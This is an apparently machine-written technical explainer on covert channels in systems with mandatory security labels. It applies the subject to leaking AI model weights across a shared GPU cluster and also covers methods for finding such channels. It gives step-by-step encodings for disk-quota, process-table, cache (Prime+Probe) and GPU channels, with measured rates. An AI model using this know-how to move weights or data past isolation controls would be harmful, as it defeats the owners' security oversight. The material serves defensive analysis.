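# Covert channels and bandwidth limits in systems that enforce security labels

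## Mandatory labels and the leaks they do not stop

A covert channel is a way for a program to pass on information in violation of its computer's security policy, usually through a shared resource that was not designed for communication. The subject dates from the early 1970s, when the US military wanted to run classified and unclassified work on the same machines. It concerns any computer that sorts data by sensitivity and tries to keep the levels separate.

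An AI developer might store a checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), on a shared cluster and label the file Secret. The label is mandatory, meaning that the system enforces it and users cannot change it at will. Two processes, or running programs, use the cluster. The high process tests the model and may read the file, while the low process compiles usage figures for the whole company and may not. If the labels work, no file or message carries the weights from the high process to the low one. But the two still share processors, memory and disks, and if someone has written them to cooperate, they may be able to pass the weights through those shared resources.

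### How labels are ordered

A label usually has two parts. One is a level, which military practice ranks from Unclassified up through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. The other is a set of categories, which can stand for projects or kinds of data. The evaluation standard known as the Orange Book (US Department of Defense, 1985) orders labels by whether one "dominates" another, meaning that its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives an example in which Top Secret with category A dominates Secret with category A but is incomparable with Secret with category B, so information may not flow in either direction between those two. An AI developer could use one category for weights and another for training methods, so that clearance for one gives no access to the other.

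Two rules based on this ordering control what programs can do. They come from a model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula built at MITRE, a US research contractor. Bell and LaPadula (1973) laid the mathematical foundations in *Secure Computer Systems*. They arrived at the rule on writing later, when they began to distinguish between modes of access.

- The simple security condition: a process may read an object, such as a file or a region of memory, only if the label of the process dominates the label of the object. The usual short form is "no reading up".
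- The *-property (pronounced "star property"): a process may write to an object only if the label of the object dominates the label of the process. The short form is "no writing down".

The usage program runs as Unclassified, so it cannot read the checkpoint. The testing program runs as Secret and can read it, but it cannot write to any Unclassified file, so it cannot make a copy that the usage program could read. Creating or deleting an object counts as writing because either one changes the object's state. An Unclassified process may write to a Secret file and might damage it, so some systems let a process write only at its own level.

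Sandhu's version of the model also assumes that labels stay fixed, because changing them could leak information. If a Secret process could raise an Unclassified file to Secret, Unclassified processes would no longer see the file, and its disappearance would pass information from high to low.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the system to enforce its labels. Nearly everything else on the machine can remain untrusted, and the two rules should still hold even if application programs are careless or malicious.

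### Why labels bind programs that authorised people run

The *-property stops a cleared employee's program from writing an Unclassified file, even though the employee could type an Unclassified memo from memory. Sandhu explains that people are trusted in this model but programs are not. Someone with a Secret clearance who wants to write an Unclassified document logs in at the Unclassified level, where their programs cannot read anything Secret.

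The reason for this distrust is the Trojan horse, a useful program with hidden functions that exploit the permissions of whoever runs it. In Sandhu's illustration, Tom has a confidential file that he wants Dick to read and Harry not to. The system uses discretionary permissions, as popular operating systems do, so the owner of a file decides who may read it. Dick could copy the file and, as owner of the copy, let Harry read it. Even if Dick is loyal, Harry can give him a good text editor that secretly makes the copy and grants Harry access to it. Sandhu considers it hardly practical for anyone who wants high assurance to insist that all software be free of such functions.

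Mandatory labels stop this trick if Tom's file is labelled Secret, Tom and Dick hold Secret clearances, and Harry has none. If Dick runs the editor at the Secret level, any copy of the file's contents is Secret or higher, and Harry's programs cannot read it. If he runs it at the Unclassified level, the editor cannot open the original. But if Harry also had a Secret clearance, the mandatory rules would let the information reach him. A developer that clears most of its staff for its model weights therefore gets little protection against those staff from labelling the weights.

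The same example shows why covert channels have no meaning in a system with only discretionary permissions. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, Gligor (1993) argues that such a system cannot determine whether a program that releases a user's data is doing what the user wants. A Trojan horse therefore does not need a covert channel, because it can send the data out through ordinary files and messages, and there is no general way to stop it without mandatory rules. On a cluster where file permissions are the only barrier around a checkpoint, looking for covert channels would be wasted effort, since the malicious program can simply copy the file.

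### Lampson's confinement problem

Mandatory rules block direct flows of information but leave indirect ones. For instance, a Secret process can take up most of a machine's memory, which passes information to an Unclassified process whose own request for memory then fails, even though neither process has touched a forbidden object. Millen's 1987 paper *Covert Channel Capacity* attributes such leaks to the sources of information a computer contains besides the stored objects to which it controls access, including the error messages that deny access.

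In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalled a meeting at MITRE about an experimental security kernel, the core of a trusted computing base. He had just proved mathematically that the kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model. The kernel's designer then explained how a process with a high security label could signal to one with a low label by using up the disk quota. The proof did not rule this out because it covered access to objects, and the signal needed no forbidden access.

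The term "covert channel" comes from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which is not about military labels. Lampson described a customer who gives confidential data to a service, which is a program owned by someone else. The customer can prevent the service from reading more than it needs, but it is harder to prevent the service from passing what it has read to its owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. He noted that a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a service that works badly gives the customer bad results as evidence.

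Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a service to leak data to its owner. The service might keep the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file the owner can read, send the owner's program a message, or encode a few bits in the bill. More subtly, it could open and close files so that the owner's program finds them locked or free, or vary its own demands on the machine so that another program detects changes in performance.

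Lampson's remedies start with total isolation, under which a confined program may call no other program. This is sufficient but useless in practice, because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. A weaker rule lets the confined program call other programs that are either trusted or also confined. The customer then has to trust the operating system, which must guard every path through itself. For the bill and the effects on performance, Lampson proposed that the customer determine what goes into them, with the system slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity to match. He conceded that this might be very inefficient. A customer willing to accept some leakage could instead limit how much the channels carry, and later standards on tolerable rates follow this less demanding approach.

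Lampson divided the routes for leaks into storage channels (files, messages and locks), legitimate channels (the bill) and covert channels, which were effects such as system load that nobody intended to carry information. As Millen explains, later writers widened "covert channel" to include both storage channels, in which a process changes shared state, and timing channels, in which it alters how long something takes. They moved Lampson's legitimate channels to a separate heading, information hiding. The *-property now deals with the most obvious of his storage channels, such as an ordinary file that the owner can read. According to Purdue University lecture slides, Steven Lipner, another early researcher, concluded in a 1975 comment that a system could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing Lampson's covert channels seemed to reduce performance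 unreasonably.

### What counts as a covert channel

The Department of Defense established the wider usage of the term in its glossary, which defines a covert channel as a communication channel through which a process can "transfer information in a manner that violates the system's security policy". Whether a channel is covert therefore depends largely on the policy. Gligor compares a policy that forbids all communication between two processes with one that permits messages from the lower process to the higher. A hidden path from low to high violates the first policy but may be an authorised route under the second.

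A leak in this sense requires a sender that can read the secret and a receiver that cannot. Proctor and Neumann (1992) point out in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* that a malicious user with a high clearance has no use for the channel, because that user can simply read the data. Even if discretionary permissions block the user, it is easier to have a Trojan horse copy the data to somewhere the user can read it than to signal it through a covert channel.

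The typical attack therefore needs two Trojan horses, one that runs high and feeds the data into the channel, and one that runs low and reconstructs it for the attacker. The attacker can do without the low one if the signal is simple enough to interpret directly. The high one does not have to be installed at a high level, because a program installed at a low level can usually execute at higher levels too. Proctor and Neumann observe that forbidding this would also make it inconvenient to install legitimate software. The channel between the two programs is typically a side effect of the TCB working properly, so correcting errors in the TCB will not necessarily remove it.

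Exploiting a covert channel is laborious. According to Millen, the attacker must plant a program, have it find and encode the sensitive data, and send the data out over a long period while a receiver runs at the same time, all without setting off alarms in the audit records. He reports that the question of whether anyone had really done it went unanswered for years, until Bob Morris said "Yes" at a workshop. A one-word answer without an example is weak evidence, though the secrecy around the subject would keep examples out of print anyway. Gligor's guide leaves out channels that only trusted administrators could exploit, on the grounds that administrators have more effective ways to disclose secrets.

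A side channel is similar to a covert channel but has no cooperating sender. The receiver learns something from the ordinary behaviour of a program that is not trying to signal. Proctor and Neumann describe an example, though they class it as a covert channel, in which a user without a Trojan horse observes how busy the system is at various security levels. On some systems, that information is useful. The difference affects estimates of leakage because a cooperating sender can choose which bits to transmit and add redundancy to correct errors, while a side channel yields only what the victim happens to reveal.

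Information hiding also differs in that the two parties are allowed to communicate, and the policy restricts only what they say. Millen's standard example is a picture in which the two lowest-order bits of each pixel hold a secret message, a change that no one would notice. In another example, the sender signals one bit by choosing which of two keys to sign a permitted message with. If a high process at an AI developer used information hiding to put fragments of the weights in approved answers to outside customers, closing every covert channel on the cluster would not stop it.

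### Bits, bytes and the size of a checkpoint

Researchers measure a covert channel by its bandwidth, the amount of information it can carry in a given time, usually in bits per second. Although the term has stuck, Millen remarks that bandwidth is properly a quantity from analogue communication, measured in hertz, and that its loose use here suggests the estimates are not very rigorous.

File sizes are measured in bytes, and a byte is eight bits. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, or eight trillion bits, so dividing terabytes by bits per second without converting understates the transfer time by a factor of eight.

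The size of a checkpoint is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight and two terabytes at two bytes. A model with 200 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 0.4 terabytes. Copies that developers save during training can be several times larger because they also hold the working data needed to resume training, but someone who only wants to run the model does not need that data. Leading AI companies generally do not publish the number of weights in their strongest models, so any typical figure for 2026 is an estimate. One terabyte is a reasonable round number for a very large model, and halving or doubling the size halves or doubles the time a leak takes.

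## How storage and timing channels carry data

The Secret testing program and the Unclassified usage program in the earlier example might share a disk. The labels cover every file on that disk but usually not the amount of free space, so two cooperating programs can send data using only that amount.

### Sending a bit through a full disk

Loepere (1984), in *Covert Channel Analysis*, a bulletin for the developers of the Multics time-sharing system, presents the filling of a shared resource as the classic storage channel. His example is a disk holding data that other programs are unlikely to touch. Suppose the attacker's programs have filled it until exactly one block is free. Each bit then takes three steps:

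1. The high process takes the last block to send a 1, or leaves it free to send a 0.
2. The low process asks for a block. It records a 1 if the system refuses and a 0 if the system grants the request.
3. Whichever process holds the block gives it back, so that one block is free again.

In ASCII, the letter K is stored as the byte 01001011. The high process sends it in eight rounds, leaving the block free for each 0 and taking it for each 1. The low process requests a block in every round and recovers the letter by recording a 0 when it gets one and a 1 when it is refused.

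No step in these rounds breaks either labelling rule. The leak comes from the count of free blocks, which both processes can affect and which has no label. Loepere describes the attacker's task as finding a piece of unlabelled information in the system that processes can write and read.

The same method works on the operating system's internal tables. In an example from Gligor, the system keeps a fixed-size table of running processes. The low process starts idle processes until the table is full. The high process then either deletes one of these processes or does nothing, and the low process tries to start another. A successful start means that the high process acted, whereas in the disk example a refusal does. The attacker can use either coding as long as both programs use the same one.

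The rate depends on how long a round takes. If the three steps take 20 milliseconds, the channel carries 50 bits per second, and sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about five seconds. A third program can spoil a bit by taking or freeing a block in the middle of a round, which is why Loepere's attacker picks a disk that other programs aren't using. Gligor calls a channel noiseless if the low process decodes every bit correctly whatever the other programs on the machine do. On a noisy channel, the sender can add redundant bits that let the receiver correct mistakes, but those bits leave less of the channel's capacity for data.

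### Keeping the two processes in step

The low process records the same bit twice if it requests a block before the high process has set the next bit, and it misses a bit if the high process sets a new one before the low process has read the last. The two programs therefore need a signal in each direction.

The low process can easily signal the high process, because mandatory labels allow information to flow upwards. It can write the current round number to an Unclassified file, which the high process may read as an acknowledgement. A policy that forbade all communication between the two levels would prevent this.

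The signal from high to low is harder to send because no permitted route exists. The attacker could use a second covert channel, such as another disk, or mix recognisable marker bits into the data, which slows the transfer somewhat. Both programs could also act at times fixed in advance if they can read the same clock. Gligor points out that a synchronising signal also transfers information, so an observer may be unable to tell it apart from the data.

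An attacker can send many bits for each synchronisation. With eight disks, the high process could set eight bits before the low process reads any, so one exchange of signals would carry a byte. Gligor calls this aggregation. The highest rates come from running several pairs of senders and receivers at the same time on different processors, which requires the system to schedule them together. Graphics processors make such parallel operation easy, so their covert channels are fast.

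### What every storage channel needs

Gligor represents a covert channel as a variable inside the TCB, together with operations that alter it and operations that reveal its value in a way that gets around the policy. For a storage channel to work, four conditions have to hold:

- Both processes can reach the same piece of system state, at least through the effects of their requests.
- The high process can change that state with an operation the system permits it to use.
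- The low process can detect the change from the result of an operation of its own, such as an error message.
- The two can order their actions, so that the low process looks after one change and before the next.

Many ordinary features of an operating system meet these conditions. UNIX does not allow a program to remove a directory that contains files. On a version of UNIX with mandatory labels, a low process can own an "upgraded" directory, whose label is higher than that of the directory containing it. The low process may not look inside the upgraded directory, but it may try to remove it. If the high process has put a file there, the removal fails, which gives the low process one bit. The channel is noiseless because the two processes can use a directory that no other program touches. Multics lacked this channel because it allowed users to remove directories with their contents. UNIX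 could do the same, but existing programs may depend on the restriction.

Another of Gligor's channels works on systems that will not unmount, or disconnect, a file system while any process has part of it in memory. The high process loads or releases a shared part of the file system, and the low process then tries to unmount the file system. A "busy" reply means one bit value and success means the other. After a success, the low process mounts the file system again for the next round. In the simpler printer-attachment channel, the high process attaches a shared printer to send a 1 or detaches it to send a 0, and the low process reads the bit by trying to attach the printer itself.

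Loepere also counts file locks, which Lampson had described, among the classic examples. Modern clusters probably have equivalents. If a scheduler rejects an Unclassified job because a Secret job has reserved the last free graphics processor, the rejection meets all four conditions, though the channel would be slow if each reservation takes seconds.

### Timing a shared processor

A timing channel can carry data through a program's use of processor time, without any error message. A single processor core normally runs one program at a time, so the operating system gives each program a turn, called a quantum. Gligor gives 50 to 1,000 milliseconds as a typical range for systems of his day. A program can end its turn early, for instance by putting itself to sleep, so the high process can choose how much of each turn to use.

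Suppose that turns last up to 100 milliseconds and only the two cooperating processes are running. The high process uses 20 milliseconds of its turn to send a 0 and 80 to send a 1. The low process reads the clock just before it gives up the processor and again when it next runs. It records a 0 for a gap under 50 milliseconds and a 1 for a longer one, then immediately gives up the processor again. If 0s and 1s are equally common, the average gap is 50 milliseconds and the channel carries almost 20 bits per second.

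Gligor says the low process can decode every bit correctly if no other program is on the machine and the turns are a suitable length. But if a third program runs for 60 milliseconds between the two clock readings, a 0 produces a gap of 80 milliseconds and the low process records a 1. In another version of the channel, the high process either runs or stays idle at each of a series of moments set in advance for both processes. The low process can detect which, because it cannot run while the high process has the processor.

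Adding processors does not remove the problem, because they still share the path to memory. At an agreed moment, the high process can make many memory accesses or none, while the low process times a fixed series of its own accesses. If the series takes longer than usual, the high process was competing for the path. Gligor notes that giving each processor its own cache, a small and fast memory for recently used data, does not close this channel. The two processes can fill their caches and keep competing for the path to memory.

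A high process can use a shared cache to send data to a low process. The cache is divided into many small sets, each with room for a few pieces of data. The low process fills one set with its own data and waits. To send a 1, the high process loads enough data into the same set to push the low process's data out. To send a 0, it does nothing. The low process then reads its data again and times the read. A slow read means that the data was no longer in the cache, so the bit was a 1. Researchers call this method Prime+Probe, and much of the recent literature builds on it.

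In Loepere's classic timing channel, the high process either forces the system to fetch many pages of memory from disk or doesn't, and the low process measures how long its own next fetch takes. Every program on the machine fetches pages, so the channel is very noisy. Loepere still thought an attacker could send data at a low but usable rate by encoding it carefully and waiting until the machine was otherwise lightly loaded.

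Gligor offers one way to distinguish storage channels from timing channels, which is by how long the signal lasts. In a storage channel, a full disk stays full until some process frees a block, so a low process can check it at any time before then. In a timing channel, a delay lasts only as long as the competition that causes it, so a low process that is not measuring at that moment loses the bit.

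### Clocks and the blurred line between storage and timing

A receiver needs a time reference to measure delays. Gligor assumes that the two processes have either a continuous clock with reasonable resolution or a time reference built from a counter in a shared file or memory segment. On a machine with several processors, one process can continuously increment a number in shared memory while the receiver reads it before and after its own work. The receiver may therefore still have a clock even if the system blurs or hides its own.

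Some receivers don't need a clock. In one of Gligor's examples, a disk arm serves requests in order of position, moving up until no requests remain above it and then back down. The low process requests position 55 and waits for the arm to arrive. The high process then requests position 57 to send a 1 or position 53 to send a 0, and the low process requests both 58 and 52. The request for 58 finishes first if the arm has gone up, and the request for 52 finishes first if it has gone down, so the low process can read the bit from the order alone.

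Modern processors may offer something similar, because they do not always carry out memory operations in the order the program lists them. *Memory DisOrder* (2026) explores a "timerless" channel in which the receiver watches for such reorderings instead of measuring time. The researchers tried to build a version in which the sender disturbs chosen cache sets, but could not complete it. The signal weakened unpredictably as they separated the two processes' memory more fully, and other configurations produced strong signals that they could not explain from any documentation. This channel is an early result, and its reliability is unproven.

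Cases like the disk arm make it hard to say where storage channels end and timing channels begin. Gligor writes that in theory "no fundamental distinction exists" between them, citing J. C. Wray's 1991 paper *An Analysis of Covert Timing Channels* among other works. He lists the disk-arm channel under timing, but his sources for that list include Paul Karger and Wray's paper *Storage Channels in Disk Arm Optimization*. Loepere wrote in 1984 that sorting channels into the two kinds can be difficult.

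The line between storage and timing channels is arguably blurred, because both work by changing some state that the processes share. In a timing channel that state may be short-lived, like a queue of memory requests, but the sender still has to alter it. Gligor calls a channel a timing channel if the two processes use a common time reference for the data or for synchronising. An attacker can often convert one kind of channel into the other. If the two programs on the full disk stop exchanging signals and act at fixed times on a shared clock, the storage channel becomes a timing channel, although the low process still learns each bit from whether its request succeeds or is refused.

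Gligor separates storage channels from timing channels only for consistency with the Orange Book, though the two classes are still convenient for describing how a receiver gets its data. Treating them as separate problems is risky when assessing a system, because a defence aimed at clocks might leave the disk-arm channel open even though the guide lists it as a timing channel.

### Measured rates on processors and memory

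The examples so far run at tens of bits per second. On modern hardware, researchers have measured rates from a few bits per second to tens of millions. These rates are usually given in kilobits (thousands of bits) per second, or kb/s, and megabits (millions of bits) per second, or Mb/s.

These figures are hard to compare. Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer (2026), in *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, reviewed 83 papers from leading conferences between 2014 and 2024 that presented attacks through shared processor hardware. They looked for 19 kinds of measurement flaw and found an average of 5.72 per paper. Some researchers count only bits that arrive with the wrong value as errors, while others also count missing and extra bits. Fayolle and colleagues also warn against comparing rates from a controlled laboratory with rates from a working cloud. The measurements below are therefore better evidence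 of the rates' order of magnitude than of which channel is fastest.

*Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (2026) compared Prime+Probe on the last-level cache, the large cache that a processor's cores share, with a new channel on a proposed cache design that compresses data to save space. Reading compressed data takes extra time, and the new channel uses that delay to send four bits per round. *On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* (2026) placed the sender and receiver on different cores of one machine. The sender varies how long a loop of jump instructions takes to run, and the receiver gets up to five bits from each measurement of that time.

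Main memory can also carry covert data. A memory chip copies the row it is reading into a buffer, and a program that needs a different row has to wait while the chip replaces the buffer's contents. *Revisiting Main Memory-Based Covert and Side Channel Attacks* (2024) measured this wait at 74 processor cycles, long enough for an ordinary program to detect. A sender can therefore signal by choosing whether to replace the receiver's row in the buffer. *RogueRFM* (2025) instead used refresh management in DDR5, a current memory standard, and tested the channel on a simulated two-core machine.

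Virtual machines add a layer of separation because each behaves like a separate computer, even though several share a host. *MeMoir* (2024) sent data from a virtual machine to its host on a Windows PC by varying the virtual machine's memory use, while a receiver on the host tracked total memory use. The researchers sent 8,000 bits this way, which takes almost 27 minutes at the speed they chose.

| Source | Shared resource | Rate | Error rate | Test conditions |
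|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* | Last-level cache, Prime+Probe | 220 kb/s | 0.91% | Leaves out time for set-up and calibration |
| *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* | Proposed compressed cache | 2.9 Mb/s | 0.98% | Leaves out time for set-up and calibration |
| *On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* | Jump instructions, separate cores | 16.1 Mb/s | 4.54% | Receiver gets an immediate signal at the start and end of each loop |
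| *RogueRFM* | DDR5 refresh management | About 500 kb/s | 0% with no other programs | Simulated two-core machine |
| *MeMoir* | Memory use of a virtual machine | 5 bits per second | Under 5% | One PC, from virtual machine to host |

The 16.1 Mb/s figure depends on unusually good synchronisation. The researchers assume, as earlier work did, that the receiver learns at once when the sender's loop starts and ends. They say that other mechanisms, such as competition for a cache or messages that the policy allows, could provide this signal. Under mandatory labels the high process may not send the low process any messages, so the attacker would need another covert channel for the signal, and that channel might limit the rate. For comparison, the paper lists three earlier channels that reached 858 kb/s, 966 kb/s and 1.41 Mb/s.

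Changes in hardware can also raise the rates. Some designs for future memory let the chips carry out simple operations, such as copying a row, without involving the processor. *Memory-Centric Computing* (2026) reports a channel that uses such copying in several parts of the memory at once and reaches 14.8 Mb/s, 6.5 times the rate of the best earlier channel through main memory. A cluster without such memory is not exposed to this channel, but an estimate made for today's machines could be too low for their successors.

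### Measured rates on graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models, so a high process is most likely to handle a checkpoint there. Researchers have built several covert channels on GPUs. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, lists one that carries 81 kilobits per second (kb/s) through a shared table of memory addresses and another that carries 10.9 kilobytes per second (about 87 kb/s) through a shared cache.

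In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Han and Talbot (2026) reached far higher rates than those two on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. A large GPU contains many cores, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. When a program requests data from memory, the core first checks whether its cache holds the data, using hardware that serves one request at a time. The sender occupies this hardware with slow requests to signal a 1 and stays idle to signal a 0, while the receiver times its own requests. Both read a clock shared across the GPU, so they can divide time into slots of a few microseconds without exchanging messages.

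Han and Talbot ran one sender and one receiver on every core. With fewer than 1% of bits wrong, the total rate was 20 Mb/s on the V100, 27 Mb/s on the A100 and 44 Mb/s on the H100, the newest of the three. The H100 has 132 cores working in parallel, each contributing about a third of a megabit per second. They attribute the increase across generations to the larger number of cores and the shorter slots that each core can tolerate.

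At 44 Mb/s, a one-terabyte checkpoint would pass from the high process to the low one in about two days. This seriously weakens the claim that checkpoints are too large for covert channels. However, the two processes must run on the same GPU cores at the same time, which NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service allows. The rate was also measured with only the sender and receiver running on the GPU, and a high process that was also running a large model would probably disturb its own signal. The low process would still have to get the data out of the cluster.

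NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is a stricter way to share a GPU that gives each user a partition with its own cores. This should remove the channel, which needs the sender and receiver on the same core, but partitions can still share other hardware. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found one such shared resource in NVIDIA's GH200, a module that joins a conventional processor to a GPU.

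The GH200 counts how often the GPU accesses each region of the CPU's memory. After 256 accesses to a region, the system moves the data in use to the GPU's own memory, where access is faster. The hardware has only 256 counters, and all partitions share them. The receiver brings a counter close to the threshold, pauses, and then makes the remaining accesses. To send a 1, the sender accesses many other regions during the pause, so that the hardware reassigns the receiver's counter and loses the count. The data then stays in the CPU's memory, which the receiver detects by timing one more access. The channel is partly a storage channel and partly a timing channel, because the sender changes a stored value and the receiver uses a clock to detect the change.

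Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent 10,000 random bits between two partitions at 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. Using two groups of counters at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%. They also built a channel from delays in the driver, the software that manages the GPU for all users. It ran at 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors but worked in only about half the runs because the researchers could not control how busy the driver was.

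At 8,500 bits per second, leaking a terabyte takes about 30 years, compared with two days when the processes share cores. Leaking a 256-bit key takes about 30 milliseconds. The partitions therefore help greatly against leaks of whole checkpoints but hardly at all against leaks of keys. NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider the finding a security issue, saying that the leakage was coarse-grained and that untrusted users do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers replied that their attack does not require users to share NVLink. They appear to have the stronger argument about covert channels, since they measured the rate between partitions meant to keep users apart.

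NVLink can also carry a channel between processes on different GPUs. In *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025), the sender copies data across the link to signal a 1 and stays idle to signal a 0, while the receiver times its own small transfers. The channel carried 70.59 kb/s with 4.78% errors on V100 GPUs in Google's cloud, and 60.71 kb/s with 1.86% errors on older P100 GPUs in a local machine. A version that read NVIDIA's traffic counters instead of timing transfers carried less than 2 kb/s, with more errors.

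Both tests placed the sender and the receiver inside one machine or one virtual machine. Zhang and colleagues found leakage between separate virtual machines, but they used it to recognise what a victim was doing and did not measure the data rate of a covert channel. They left newer versions of the link for future work. Applying their figures directly to a current training cluster would be unwise, because the GPUs there exchange data over faster links and a busy job would add a lot of noise.

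### From the laboratory to a busy cluster

Most of these experiments assume that the sender and receiver already share hardware. In a public cloud, an attacker has to arrange that first. *Bit of a Close Talker* (2025) describes sharing a physical host as an important and common requirement, which attackers have met by starting many virtual machines or by exploiting patterns in how the provider places them. At an AI developer, this may be easier. An employee who can submit jobs at both levels, or whose Trojan horse runs in a colleague's Secret job, might get the sender and receiver onto one machine through the ordinary scheduler.

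Other programs add noise to the channel. In the *RogueRFM* simulation, the receiver read every bit correctly when only the sender and receiver were running. Its accuracy fell to 85% on average with one other program running and to 83% with two. If the errors fall at random, a 15% error rate reduces the usable data rate to less than half of the raw rate, because the sender must add redundancy to correct them. The researchers recovered part of the loss by realigning the sender and the receiver after every 100 bits, which raised the accuracy with two other programs to 90%.

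Some channels tolerate noise better. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) studied memory with built-in protection against RowHammer, a fault in which repeated use of one row corrupts its neighbours. The protective measures cause delays that another program can detect. The channel's capacity, meaning the rate left after allowing for errors, stayed above 20.9 kb/s until the noise reached 88% of the researchers' scale, a level they compare to a deliberate attack on the memory's performance. Using three kinds of signal instead of two raised the capacity to 46.7 kb/s, but with four the receiver confused them so often that the capacity fell to 10.1 kb/s.

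The best evidence from a working cloud concerns a side channel. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a program on Google Cloud Run, which runs many customers' code on shared machines. Before using Prime+Probe, an attacker must work out which of its own data falls into which part of the cache. Noise from other customers made the standard methods for this take 10 to 24 times as long as on a quiet local machine. At that speed, preparing the whole cache would have taken at least 14.6 hours, far longer than most programs stay on one host.

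Zhao and colleagues then developed methods that did the same job in 2.4 minutes. Once they were on the victim's host, their complete attack took about 19 seconds and recovered a median of 81% of the secret bits it targeted. Amazon had dismissed such attacks as impractical in a description of its cloud's security. A covert channel should be easier to operate, since its sender cooperates. Fayolle and colleagues also mention an earlier cache channel, designed for the cloud, that used error correction and carried tens of kilobytes per second in a realistic setting with no observable errors.

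A busy cluster therefore does not necessarily reduce laboratory rates to almost nothing. The loss seems to depend heavily on the channel and on how hard the attacker works to cope with noise. An attacker sending a small secret can also wait until the machine is quiet, as Loepere suggested for Multics. Waiting is harder with a whole checkpoint, because even the fastest channel measured here would need about two days of quiet conditions in total.

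## Finding the channels in a system

Researchers found the hardware channels measured above by suspecting particular components and designing experiments to test them. An organisation that relies on mandatory labels needs a more systematic search, since an attacker can use any channel the defenders have missed. Gligor describes the aim as finding every variable inside the TCB that could carry a signal, and the operations that alter and reveal it.

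Analysts can look for these combinations in reference manuals, design specifications or source code. Every system has manuals, but they describe the TCB from the outside, so analysts have to guess what happens inside. Manuals also tend to be available too late for the designers to remove a feature that causes a channel. A formal specification, which describes the design mathematically, is available earlier, and software tools can process it. But it may omit parts of the finished system. On SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, a significant amount of the code had no counterpart in the specification. This code did jobs such as auditing and debugging, and Gligor warns that its variables could still provide storage channels.

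Source code is the most complete description of the software, but analysing it takes a lot of skilled work. One manual analysis of Secure Xenix, a version of UNIX with mandatory labels, took two programmer-years.

### Tracing information through code

Syntactic information-flow analysis starts from a formal specification or source code in which every variable has a security level. A tool goes through the statements and records where information moves. The statement "a := b" copies b into a, so information flows from b to a. The statement "if v = k then w := b else w := c" also creates a flow from v to w, because a process that sees w may be able to work out whether v equaled k.

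The policy allows a flow from one variable to another only if the destination's level dominates the source's. For "a := b", this gives the formula level(a) ≥ level(b). The tool combines the formulas along each path through an operation, and a theorem prover tries to prove them. The output lists the formulas that the prover could not prove, and each may point to a channel.

In the full-disk example, the operation that allocates blocks contains a statement such as "if free > 0 then reply := granted else reply := refused". Information flows from the number of free blocks to the reply. Secret processes affect that number, so its level should be at least Secret, but the reply to an Unclassified process is Unclassified. The prover therefore cannot prove the formula requiring the reply's level to be at least as high as the number's, and the analyst gets a warning.

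This method finds every flow that leads to a channel in the specification or code it examines, and analysts can apply it to one operation at a time. However, it produces many false alarms. On SCOMP, the tool left 68 formulas unproved, and only 14 of them corresponded to flows that caused covert channels. In another case that Gligor cites, a tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false.

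The false alarms arise because variables inside the TCB often have no fixed level. In an example from Secure Xenix, a single operation both sets and reads a field of a message queue. The field's level depends on which process is calling, so the prover cannot prove the formula. But the code checks the caller's permission before it sets the field and again before it reveals anything, so information can flow only where the policy allows. The tool analyzes only the form of the statements, so it does not account for the effect of these checks.

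Later tools took the checks into account. *Formal Methods and Automated Tool for Timing-Channel Identification in TCB Source Code* (He and Gligor, 1992) describes a tool that analyzes the C code of a TCB together with the security rules the code implements. For each illegal flow, the tool lists the variable, the operations that alter and reveal it, and the conditions under which they do so. He and Gligor applied it to Secure Xenix and report that it produces no false illegal flows of this kind.

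### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer (1983), in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, proposed a method that does not need a formal specification. It works from an English description, a specification, source code or a mixture of them, and its output is a table of shared resources that might carry a signal. The analyst builds and reads the table in four steps:

1. List the attributes of every shared resource as rows and the system's operations as columns.
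2. Write R where an operation refers to an attribute and M where it modifies one. In an English description, words such as "if" and "checks" usually indicate an R, and words such as "set" and "replace" indicate an M.
3. Add indirect references. If an operation refers to one attribute, and another operation sets that attribute on the basis of a second, the first operation also gets an R for the second attribute. Repeat this until there is nothing left to add.
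4. For each row that contains both an R and an M, ask whether a high process could make the change and a low process could detect it.

A disk might have three operations. *Append* adds a block to a file if the disk has a free block, *Shrink* gives a block back to the disk, and *Report size* returns the length of a file. All three check the file's label first.

| Attribute | Append | Shrink | Report size |
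|---|---|---|---|
| Number of free blocks | R, M | R, M | R (added in step 3) |
| Size of the file | R, M | R, M | R |
| Label of the file | R | R | R |

The Report size operation does not read the number of free blocks, so its entry in that row is empty at first. But Append lengthens a file only if a block is free, so a process can learn whether the disk was full by trying to append a block and then asking for the file's size. Step 3 therefore adds an R to the entry.

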